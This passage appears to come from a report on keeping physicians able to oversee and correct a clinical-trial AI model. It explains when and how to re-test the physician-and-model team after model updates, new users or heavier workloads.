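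Regularly having people read cases without the model shows whether they are losing the skill they need to correct it. The Drug A physicians' provisional decisions may be too hasty to show this, so every few months the company could give them stored cases, tell them that no rating will follow, and compare the results with those from before launch. It could also include some cases with deliberately wrong ratings in the same session.

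Some changes call for a new team study even if none of these checks has found a problem. The clearest example is a new version of the model, even one that performs better alone. In the pilot, the physician kept 89% of correctly flagged participants in hospital and caught 60% of those the model missed. If a new version raised the model's sensitivity from 90% to 94% and the physician behaved as before, team sensitivity would rise only from 86% to 87.2%. But the cases the new version still missed might be the hardest for the physician to notice. If the physician caught only 30% of them, team sensitivity would be 85.4%, slightly lower than with the old version.

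New users, especially those with less experience than the people in the original study, are another reason to repeat the evaluation, and so is a heavier workload. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports Green's comment that overseers are often on tight schedules with many cases to review. A hospital that doubles the number of cases per physician has changed the arrangement that the company tested, even though the software is the same. Changes to the screen, the cut-off or the mix of patients can matter too.

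Repeating a full study after every minor update would be impractical. The company could first run the new version on stored cases and count how many ratings change, then give physicians a sample of the cases whose ratings changed. If the physicians handle these cases as well as before, a full study may be unnecessary. The original rationale should state how large a change triggers each step, because a company that has already paid for an update will be tempted to call it minor.

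This plan works only if the company knows that the model has changed. BIO told the FDA that drug companies often use outside vendors' models without having complete access to them. Such a company's contract should require the vendor to give notice of every update and to let the company keep using the tested version until it has checked the new one.
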